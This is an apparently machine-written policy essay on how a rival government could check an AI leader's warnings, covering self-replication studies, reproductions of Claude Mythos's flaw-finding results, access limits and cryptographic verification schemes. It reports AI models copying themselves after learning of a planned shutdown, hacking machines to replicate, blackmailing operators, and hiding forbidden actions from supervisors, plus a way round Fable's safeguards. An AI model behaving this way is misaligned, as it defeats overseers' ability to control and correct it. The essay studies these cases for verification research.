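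The experiments show less than the papers' titles suggest. The researchers told the models to copy themselves, supplied the login details, and put the weights and start-up scripts in the folder where each model began work. Copying files and starting a server under those conditions is ordinary system administration. An escaped system would also have to get hold of expensive chips and keep people from noticing. In the 2024 test of whether a model would avoid being shut down, the order to copy itself came from code that the researchers had planted. The 2025 paper describes a system that copied itself without instructions after it learned of a planned shutdown, but a few successful cases don't show how often that would happen. So the Fudan work is much better evidence that models can copy themselves than that they would do so on their own. The 2024 paper's warning that AI systems could form a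 species and collude against people goes far beyond what ten trials per model can support.

A newer study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), removed one of these forms of help by requiring the models to break into the target machine themselves before copying anything to it. Two of Alibaba's open-weight models produced a working copy in 19 and 33 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot reach its own weights, so it copied Alibaba's instead, and it succeeded in 81 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had managed only 6 percent. A Chinese laboratory that ran this test on Chinese models would therefore learn that the danger was real, but would underestimate how well the leader's model could perform the task.

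### What Shanghai AI Laboratory measured

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, runs broader tests. It wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets a yellow line for each danger as an early warning, and a red line for risks that nobody should accept. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI that does its own research without control. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed the yellow line for self-replication and strategic deception.

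Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the newest edition, came out in February 2026 and updates five of these areas. It adds 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and a method that repairs flaws automatically by having attacking and defending AI compete. In November Concordia AI also produced, with Z.ai, a framework for open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Z.ai has a commercial interest in open-weight models remaining acceptable, much as Anthropic has an interest in closed ones.

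A Chinese official would probably give these reports more weight than anything Anthropic publishes. But the laboratory could test only the models it had access to. It found that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's customer list did not include Chinese institutes. Domestic testing can therefore reassure a government about older models while a foreign company is warning about newer ones.

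### Attempts to reproduce Mythos's findings

Software flaws are unusually well suited to replication because the faulty code stays public after someone fixes it. In the weeks after Anthropic's announcement in April, several teams used old copies of the code to test whether other models could find the flaws Mythos had found.

The best-known test was Aisle's, in which eight small or cheap models all spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system when shown the faulty function. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* also reports two tests in which the models did worse. On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, only one of the eight recovered the whole chain of reasoning, even though the prompt told the models which kind of arithmetic to consider. Fort then gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognised every time that the code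 was safe, and three reported a flaw every time. Spotting the original flaw is weaker evidence of skill in a model that also reports flaws in safe code.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep withheld the hints and gave five models, including ones from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, the whole file and eight attempts at each flaw. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw. When Semgrep gave them only the relevant function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained how the FreeBSD flaw worked in all eight attempts, and Alibaba's model did in six, but the OpenBSD flaw remained difficult.

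According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts. The same model had missed it all eight times when Semgrep gave it the whole file. Vidoc had the model divide the file into pieces, then sent a separate agent to examine each one. GPT-5.4 missed the flaw all three times under the same procedure. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in an encryption library, but got only part of the way on two others.

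These results differ partly because the teams gave different kinds of help. Anyone can divide a file into pieces, but only someone who already knows where the flaw is can point to the right arithmetic. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how Aisle later answered this objection with a program that used cheap models to scan the entire core of both operating systems. The program found the FreeBSD flaw without hand-picked code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owners' permission), notes that Aisle did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

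The blogger clearbluejar then ran Aisle's method on about 50 files with two open-weight models. The models missed the FreeBSD flaw at first. A second run found it but also raised 30 false alarms, which an extra filtering step cut to five. *Code-Augur*'s system, running on DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro, found a flaw that Mythos had first reported in the wolfSSL encryption library. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39.

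University researchers David and Gervais (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the right file for each of six flaws and three attempts at each, with no hint about what was wrong. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in none. The last two results are weak evidence about current models. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, and the Kimi version dates from July 2025.

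### Why the reproductions settled so little

Fort's company, Aisle, sells tools that find flaws in code, as do Semgrep and Vidoc. Aisle and Vidoc gain if customers believe that the surrounding system matters more than the model. The penetration tester also points out that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advises Aisle. Schneier called Mythos marketing hype and cited Aisle's research as his main evidence. A Chinese laboratory assessing Anthropic's claim had no more reason to trust the critics' marketing than Anthropic's.

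The critics and Anthropic were also partly talking about different abilities. Finding a flaw is easier than writing an attack that exploits it, and none of these experiments produced a working version of the FreeBSD attack that Anthropic described. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write attacks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Companies in Anthropic's programme reported many more flaws than before, but they had received free use of the model, so heavier use might explain much of the increase.

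Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. According to the penetration tester, it found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April. A rival could argue that Mythos is dangerous or that it isn't, depending on which case it chose.

Sceptics treated each successful reproduction as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. That is fair on whether Mythos was unique or Anthropic needed to restrict it. But the reproductions should make rivals more inclined to believe that advanced AI is dangerous. If a model that costs a few dollars to run can find serious flaws in an operating system, the danger is real and has already spread beyond the leader. The reproductions also weaken the leader's request for a pause, because a pause by the most advanced companies would not remove an ability that cheap models already have.

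### How far behind are the rivals?

If evidence appears only in the strongest models, a rival can't test the claim on its own models until it catches up. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's ability to find and repair software flaws, cites two recent estimates of how long that takes. Epoch AI puts Chinese and open-weight models about 4 months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 4 to 7 months, but only for cyber tasks. The survey's own comparison of security scores gives about 8 months, though it could not distinguish Z.ai's GLM 5.3 from one restricted model that was four months older.

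A lag in months can be turned into a difference in ability. If the length of the tasks that leading models can finish doubles every four months, as METR found, a leader whose rival is *L* months behind can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/4).

With a 4-month lag, a rival's model could handle tasks half as long as the leader's could, and with a 7-month lag, tasks about 3.4 times shorter. If the leader's model could finish tasks that take a person 16 hours, the rival's would manage tasks of roughly 5 to 8 hours.

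This calculation mixes different measures. METR's doubling time is for the length of tasks, mostly in software, while the lags come from benchmark scores, which in the British case cover only cyber tasks. A model that is four months behind on one measure may be level or further behind on the other. If task length doubled every seven months instead of every four, the same lags would also give smaller factors, of about 1.5 to 2.

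The gap between open-weight and closed models varies a lot by task. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on finding unknown flaws in the compiled core of Windows, without its source code. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each, and the closed flagships found 25 to 116. A Chinese laboratory that repeated the test with open-weight models would learn that AI can find new flaws in Windows, but it might underestimate the number several-fold.

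Released models are also all that outsiders can compare. David Sacks said in June that the American lead over China was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have much better unreleased models. American companies hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models. If the Chinese government can look inside its own laboratories, it knows more about Chinese models than any Western analyst does.

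### The months when nobody else can check

The leader's evidence matters most during these months, when a warning can do the most good and the rival can't yet find out for itself. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to let defenders start work before similar models became widely available, but Chinese security teams could neither use the model nor check Anthropic's claim about it at home.

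It is often sensible for a rival to wait four to seven months to check a single warning about a single model. But by the time the rival has confirmed the claim, the leader has a newer model and probably a newer warning, so a rival that always waits will always be confirming the previous warning. If the next model is the first that its developer cannot control, the rival will confirm the danger by building such a model itself.

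Waiting does let the rival check the leader's earlier warnings. It can already partly check Anthropic's April claim. Lbath and colleagues find that AI agents could discover, confirm and repair real flaws without human help by October 2025, before Mythos, and that open-weight models then caught up on discovering and confirming them. So Anthropic was right that the ability existed and that others would soon have it, but others had come closer than the announcement suggested.

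AI developers' wider forecast, that attacks might follow repairs within hours, is harder to judge. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026 and a larger share were severe, but the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably. Anyone can consult those records without access to a model, but they do not show whether the forecast was wrong or early, or whether the defenders' head start prevented the faster attacks.

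### What a leader can safely publish

A leader could let rivals check its claims sooner by publishing instructions for reproducing its results. For a dangerous capability, though, those instructions would help others acquire it. Anyone who can reproduce a working attack can carry one out, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains much of what a weapon-maker would want to know. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers involve sensitive national security information that could leak to rivals.

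Instructions for reproducing a behavioural failure usually give away much less. Anthropic could publish its blackmail scenario because no developer wants a model that blackmails its operators, and a Chinese laboratory that runs the scenario learns only about its own model's faults.

Some failures are exceptions because they occur only in models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI could not share everything needed to repeat the attack on Hugging Face without sharing a model capable of such an attack. Explaining why a model misbehaves may also require the company to describe how it trained the model, which is commercially valuable information. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings, as a safety technique that also made models perform better. A rival given a full account of a training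 failure might learn both how to avoid it and how to build a stronger model.

A leader can wait to publish software flaws until somebody has repaired them, which is why the reproductions covered so few of Mythos's findings. Vidoc Security notes that more than 99 percent were still undisclosed when it wrote. The public could check the least alarming findings first. David and Gervais had to leave out many of the most dramatic ones, including browser flaws and complete attacks, because outsiders could not inspect them.

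Anthropic published *hashes* in place of some undisclosed findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that gives the same code. When Anthropic releases a report on a flaw, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the report existed, word for word, in April. The hash does not show that the report is correct. Readers can judge that only once they have the report, and the evidence matters most before then. But a company that published hashes of all its findings, including the ones that turned out to be wrong, would give its rivals a record that it could not edit later.

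In the early 1960s the United States gave its Cold War rival, the Soviet Union, the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that it could do so because the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. They conclude that shared protocols and methods of verification are among the safest areas for rivals to work on together. Two laboratories could, for example, agree on how to run and score a test of hacking ability while each kept secret the software flaws it used in the test. Each would have to trust that the other's flaws were as hard to find as its own.

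## What access could a leader give a rival without giving away the technology?

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked the company to let China use the model, and Anthropic refused. They were at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. The New York Times reported the request on 12 May, and foreign retellings differ slightly on what the representative wanted. Brazil's Exame, in *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026), reports a request to give the Beijing government access. Taiwan's 自由時報, in *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), reports a request to change the company's policy so that China could obtain the model.

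It is unclear whom the representative spoke for. According to Exame, the approach did not come from the Chinese government. But the meeting was a *track two* dialogue, in which participants do not officially represent their governments, and governments often use such talks to sound each other out before formal diplomacy. The request alarmed the White House's National Security Council, and some officials concluded that Beijing would try any route to the best American AI. They may have been right, but a Chinese researcher who only wanted to know whether Anthropic's warning was true might have made the same request.

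Anthropic had a good reason to refuse, since anyone who can use Mythos freely can use it to find flaws in other people's software. But the refusal left the Chinese side unable to check the warning. A leader can offer a rival several forms of limited access.

### Who controls the access

The US government may not let a company offer rivals such access. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the method and used it to look for software flaws, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export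 controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

On 26 June the US government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). It withdrew the whole order a few days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself and offered officials earlier access to new models.

The order matters to anyone who hopes to invite a rival's scientists in. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, and notes that it covered foreigners inside the United States. Letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the country counts as sending it abroad, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*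 (2026) quotes the commerce secretary's announcement that even deemed exports of the two models no longer need a licence. But the government imposed the rule in an afternoon and could do so again, so a Chinese laboratory can't rely on an American company's promise of access unless Washington backs it.

Anthropic had also set its own limits when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. It added *classifiers*, small AI systems that detect certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of frontier models, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model.

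Anthropic at first hid the switch from Fable to Opus 4.8 when users made requests about building frontier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that AI researchers protested, and that within two days the company apologised and made the switch visible, though it kept the restriction. The hidden switch would have ruined Fable as evidence, because a tester whose questions looked like AI research would have been scoring Opus 4.8 without knowing it.

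### From transcripts to weights

So far the American and Chinese governments have discussed sharing test methods, which involves no access to a model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warns that learning to test for an ability may indirectly help a developer build it. He still thinks the two countries could share fairly general information, partly because Chinese laboratories are far behind American ones in testing for severe dangers. Weak testing would also make it harder for a laboratory to judge a leader's evidence.

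*Transcripts* are the next step up. The leader can make them harder to doctor by hashing each one as soon as a run ends and sending the hash to the rival the same day. The rival then knows that nobody edited the text later, though it still can't tell whether a model wrote it. The model's written reasoning is the best evidence of intent, as the Hugging Face transcripts showed, but it is also good training material for a weaker model. If the leader cuts it out, the rival receives a list of actions that it can dismiss as mistakes.

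With *supervised queries*, the rival writes requests, and the leader's staff pass them to the model and refuse any that look dangerous. This lets the rival try ideas that the leader never thought of. The obvious risk is distillation, in which the rival trains its own model on the answers, but that risk depends on the number of exchanges. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its coding and reasoning. A supervised test of 500 questions, each asked 20 times, would produce 10,000 exchanges, less than 1/1,600 of the number in that alleged campaign. The rival could still use those exchanges to ask about problems its engineers are stuck on, so the leader would want to limit the subjects as well as the number.

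The extra loss is even smaller for a model already on sale. The Next Web reports that Chinese developers buy access to Claude from resellers on Taobao and Telegram, sometimes at a tenth of the list price. But every answer from a restricted model like Mythos would be new to them. The rival's questions would also show the leader what the rival worries about and how well it can test.

A *visiting team* works in the leader's offices, as the investigators from METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Visitors can question the engineers, ask for records that nobody had prepared, and come back for more if the first batch is incomplete. A rival's visitors would also learn much that is unrelated to the warning. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors in a data centre could gather details of the hardware, its weaknesses and the security systems around it. Visitors would also remember whatever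 the staff explained to them, which exit searches could not prevent.

A *jointly watched facility* moves the test to a building that both sides have inspected. The leader brings the model, and only an agreed result leaves. Without learning anything about the leader's offices, the rival can do almost everything it could do with its own copy of the weights, including changing the instructions, examining the model's internal activity, and retraining a copy to see whether the behaviour goes away. However, one hidden transmitter or smuggled drive could give the rival the whole model.

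Choosing a site would also be politically difficult. A site in a third country would need advanced chips, and on 16 November the Commerce Department took steps to restrict Chinese use of such chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A site in the United States or China would require one side to work on the other's territory.

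Handing over a model's *weights* would let the rival check everything that can be learned from the model itself, but the leader could never take them back. The leader could hand over an old model instead. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, a model the leader retired a year ago would add little to what they can already do, and they could study a failure in it for as long as they liked. But the most alarming findings usually concern the newest models. A copied file could also reach criminals, who may be much further behind than a Chinese laboratory and so gain more from an old model.

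### Checking without seeing

Cryptography and chip design could let a rival verify more with less access. Some of the tools are ordinary and could be used now, while others exist only as research.

A *hash*, the kind of short code that Anthropic published for undisclosed software flaws, can also identify the model being tested, because changing a single weight produces a completely different code. The leader hashes the whole file of weights and sends the code to the rival in advance. On the day of the test, a machine that both sides trust recalculates the code from the file that is about to run. If the codes match, nobody has swapped or retrained the model since the leader sent the code. The leader should also hash the instructions, settings and surrounding software, because a hidden instruction alone could cause the misbehaviour.

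Hashing is routine even for the largest models. But a match shows only that two files are identical, not how the leader made the model or whether its own staff use it.

With *sealed test questions*, which need no new technology, the rival does the hashing. It writes its questions, adds a long random string so that the leader can't confirm a guessed question by hashing it, and hands over only the hash. Once the leader has fixed its model, the rival reveals the questions and the string, and the leader recalculates the hash to confirm that the questions are the original ones. This prevents the leader from preparing its model for the questions and the rival from rewriting them after seeing the model's first answers.

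*Hardware attestation* is meant for a rival who is not in the room:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key inside the chip at the factory.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software and the model it has loaded.
3. The chip signs those hashes with its key.
4. The rival checks the signature against the maker's published certificates, and so learns that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software and that model.

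Some processors already on sale, including some of Nvidia's AI chips, have a version of this feature, and cloud companies use them to assure customers that nobody can read their data. Those customers trust the chip's maker and don't expect the cloud company to attack its own hardware. A Chinese ministry would have to trust an American maker, and the leader would keep the machines in its own building, where it would have plenty of time to tamper with them. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues called methods for verifying the use of AI hardware "nascent" and said they would probably have to withstand physical tampering or be backed up by spot checks. The components exist at frontier scale, but a system that a hostile government could accept has only been proposed.

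A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball and doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks a friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the man is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

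A leader could in principle give a similar proof that the model with the agreed hash answered the rival's sealed question, and that an agreed scoring program counts the answer as a success. The rival would see neither the weights nor the answer, so it would have no output to train its own model on. But the proof has to cover the model's arithmetic, so producing it takes far more computation than producing the answer. Researchers have made such proofs for models much smaller than today's flagships, but proofs for a flagship working for hours on a task remain a proposal.

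These proofs also work much better for claims about capability than for claims about behaviour. A program can check whether a model retrieved a secret code from a locked machine, but it can't easily determine whether a model meant to deceive. A rival that receives only the verdict has no transcript from which to judge the model's intent for itself.

A simpler test could demonstrate hacking ability while revealing only the result. The rival puts a secret code on a protected machine, and the leader's model has to retrieve it. The leader never explains how the model got in. But if the rival can record what happens on the machine, it will learn a working attack, so the machine would have to be in the joint facility. The rival would also want to know that no human hacker had helped.

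### One test from start to finish

Suppose the leader says its unreleased model takes forbidden actions and hides them from its supervisor in about 30 percent of runs when doing routine maintenance on a computer network. The rival thinks the true figure is at most 5 percent. The two sides could settle this with a test like the following, which uses only hashes, sealed questions and a joint facility.

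1. They write down the claim, the definition of hiding, and a pass mark of 15 cases in 100 runs. A model with a true rate of 30 percent would miss that mark less than once in 1,000 tests, and a model with a true rate of 5 percent would reach it less than once in 1,000.
2. The leader hashes the weights, instructions, settings and software together and gives the rival the hash.
3. The rival writes 1,000 maintenance scenarios, seals them, and gives the leader their hash.
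4. They draw 100 scenarios by lot. Each side seals a random number, both open their numbers, and the sum determines the draw. Neither side can steer it, because each commits to a number before seeing the other's.
5. In the joint facility, on machines with no outside connection, each side uses its own program to recalculate the model's hash.
6. The leader's staff read each scenario just before it runs. They may reject it, for example if it would make the model solve the rival's research problems, and the next scenario in the draw replaces it. More than 10 rejections void the test.
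7. Both sides read the transcripts on screen and score them separately. A run counts towards the 15 only if both agree that the model hid something.
8. A signed score sheet leaves the building. Both sides watch as staff destroy the drives.

If each run involves 200 exchanges between the model and the network, the rival's staff see 20,000 exchanges and take no copies. The alleged distillation campaign involved 800 times as many exchanges.

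The leader still has to trust that the building contains no device that could copy the weights, and that the scrapped drives are the ones that held the model. It also has to accept that skilled visitors will remember some of what they read.

The rival has to take more on trust, including that the machine runs the same file it hashed and that nobody is steering the model from outside. The procedure can't show that the file holds the model the leader uses for its own work. It also can't show that the model behaves the same way at work as in a sealed room, which is doubtful for a system that can recognise a test. If the two sides wrote any of the checking software together, each might also suspect the other of hiding a flaw in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

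### Was the model trained to fail?

The rival's hardest remaining doubt is that the leader trained the model to misbehave before hashing it, and repeating the test won't remove that doubt. Suppose the rival thinks that a leader with no genuine problem would rig a model 10 percent of the time. The model is then at most 10 times as likely to pass the test if the problem is real. A rival that began by putting the chance of a real problem at 20 percent should raise it to at most 71 percent, even if the model passes the same test 1,000 times. If the rival puts the chance of rigging at 50 percent, the limit is 33 percent.

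This objection mostly doesn't apply to claims about what a model can do. A leader that trains a model to break into networks and then shows it doing so has proved that such a model exists.

To support a behaviour claim, the leader would have to open its training records and start preparing early. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The leader could hash each copy, and the batch of data used after it, and give the hashes to the rival months before it had anything to warn about. If it later issued a warning, the rival would choose some intervals, and the two sides would repeat the training for those intervals in the joint facility to check that the recorded data turn one saved copy into the next. If the leader had trained the model to misbehave, it would have to include the data it used in the records, where the rival could find them, or the repeated training would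 not match.

Letting a rival check the training run by repeating random parts of it would expose the leader's data and methods, which may be worth as much to the rival as the weights. Repeating even a small part of a frontier training run takes many chips, and rounding differences keep two honest runs from matching exactly. Random checks can also miss a short burst of rigged training. If the leader hid it in one interval out of 100, checking five at random would find it only 5 percent of the time. The rival would do better to check the final stages, where a comparatively small amount of data can change how a model behaves.

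Bucknall and colleagues say rivals could work together on methods for confirming that a developer trained a model on a stated dataset. They distinguish this from the harder task of discovering what the data were. But a rival that confirmed only the dataset's hash, without reading the data, would not notice if the data taught the model to misbehave.

### Checking a danger and checking a treaty

Most published designs for verification between rival powers are meant to check whether each side is keeping an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the most advanced AI work. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring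 for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

A danger claim concerns a single model that the leader is eager to show, whereas treaty inspectors have to search a whole country because one secret data centre could defeat the agreement. Inspectors also worry that a country is hiding a strong model, while a rival that hears a warning worries that the leader has made its model look more dangerous than it is. A tool that proves how many chips a company has used is therefore almost no help in checking whether its model really deceives people.

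Treaty monitoring mostly counts chips and measures their use, so it can avoid looking at a model's answers. Scher and colleagues still see a risk that it would leak sensitive information. A test of a danger claim has to reveal some of what the model does, so it will usually leak more about the model itself. The two kinds of checking overlap mainly in training records. If monitors were already logging what a leader's chips did, those logs would help show whether anyone had trained a model to fail the test.

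Because of this difference, a leader can take only limited reassurance from Bucknall and colleagues' view that verification is among the safest areas for rivals to work on together. They judged joint testing of models riskier, after weighing four dangers: advancing AI everywhere, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do harm. Verification can be relatively safe because the parties can restrict it to agreed facts. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Testing a dangerous model is still in the riskier category, even if all the tools around it are in the safer one.

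Rivals could still develop those tools together before anyone has a warning to prove. They could rehearse the whole procedure on an open-weight model from either country, arguing over the definition of hiding, trying to cheat the hash check, and seeing how many scenarios the leader's staff would reject. The weights of such a model are already public, so neither side would lose anything if the rehearsal went wrong.

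## Who could vouch for the evidence to both sides?

A rival that examines the leader's model itself may pick up some of the model's abilities. *Third-party validation* could avoid this by having a body that is neither the leader nor the rival examine the model and give the rival only its verdict. But the rival would have to trust the validator, and the bodies that can test the strongest models today are mostly American or belong to American allies.

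### Five tests of a validator

A rival can ask five questions about any body that offers to vouch for the leader's evidence. Who appoints its members, and can the leader replace them? Who funds it? How much may it examine, from only published papers up to an unreleased model with its full reasoning? May it publish a finding that the leader, or the leader's government, would rather hide? Do the rival's own nationals take part, so that someone the rival already trusts has seen the evidence?

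Evaluators' freedom to publish matters because a leader could otherwise hire several and release only the reports it likes. If each evaluator has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly confirming a false claim, a leader that hires five has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one false confirmation.

Who appoints and pays the validator affects which side the rival expects it to favor. Suppose an honest validator would confirm 90 percent of true warnings and 10 percent of false ones, and the rival initially thinks a warning has a 20 percent chance of being true. If the rival is sure the validator is honest, a confirmation raises that estimate to 69 percent. If the rival sees a 30 percent chance that the validator would confirm anything the leader said, a confirmation raises it only to 39 percent.

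Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the validator dislikes the leader and would reject anything it said. The validator would then confirm true claims 63 percent of the time and false ones 7 percent of the time. True claims are still nine times as likely to be confirmed as false ones, so a confirmation should persuade the rival as much as one from an honest body. A leader with a true warning might therefore do best with a validator from the rival's side, as long as the leader can accept a 37 percent chance of rejection.

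### The British institute and Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute has tested a restricted model, which most validators can't do. In April 2026 it ran Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

Three successes are enough to show that the model can do it. They give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds, because 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. The improvement in May could also be luck. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about one time in five. The institute also acknowledged that its simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show what Mythos would do against a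 well-guarded one.

The institute's test was a good answer to a rival company that suspected Anthropic of inventing its results, because the institute designed the test and Anthropic doesn't appoint or pay its staff. The institute's researchers also publish work that developers may not like, including the comparison between research on AI scheming and research on the signing apes. The weak point is that the institute relies on developers to give it access to their unreleased models voluntarily, and a developer that disliked a report could give it less access next time.

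Beijing has more reason to hesitate, because Britain shares intelligence with the United States and backed its case on Iraq in 2003. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that Britain and eight other countries had joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The State Department said when the wider American initiative began that it did not mean to isolate any country, but a Chinese spokesperson responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings".

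Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore also signed the declaration, and each has its own AI safety institute. A Chinese official looking for a neutral government with the skill to test a frontier model would find few left.

Still, exaggerating Mythos as a favour to Washington would also mislead British banks, hospitals and power companies, which plan their defences partly on what the institute says. Britain's motive to deceive is weaker here than it was when it argued for war. Chinese specialists could reduce the remaining doubt by writing a simulated network, sealed in advance, for the British to run.

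### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, which measured how quickly AI systems are taking on longer tasks, is an American non-profit funded by donations. Researchers in rival companies, who can follow its methods, take its reports seriously. But it can examine only what a developer gives it access to. In the Hugging Face investigation, its staff could answer only the questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

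Embedded evaluators are meant to see far more. Amodei pledged them in September, and Anthropic had begun working with them by November. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the pledge.

Evaluators with employee-like access could check whether a company that asks others to slow down has slowed down itself. They would see which training runs are under way, how much computing power those runs use and whether managers override the safety staff. This would help rivals judge whether the company's warning is a stalling tactic. A METR report on a finished model wouldn't, because testing a model can't show whether its developer has slowed down.

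The weakness of this arrangement is that an evaluator who spends a year among a company's staff depends on their goodwill for information and may hope to work there one day. Financial auditors face the same temptation to be lenient, but they can lose their licences for signing false accounts, whereas AI evaluators aren't licensed. The pledge's value to a rival therefore depends on its terms, above all on whether the company chooses the evaluators, can dismiss them, or can edit what they publish.

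Even good terms for the evaluators would do little to convince China. Amodei's essay treats cooperation with authoritarian governments as a separate step, so the evaluators will probably be citizens of the United States or its allies. After Washington's order in June, Anthropic could hardly offer a Chinese scientist a place on its own.

### China's own counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. It began in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups inside the industry ministry. The association's listed address and telephone number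 are at Tsinghua.

The association is well placed to get a hearing in Beijing. Its experts include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Several of the association's experts have publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI.

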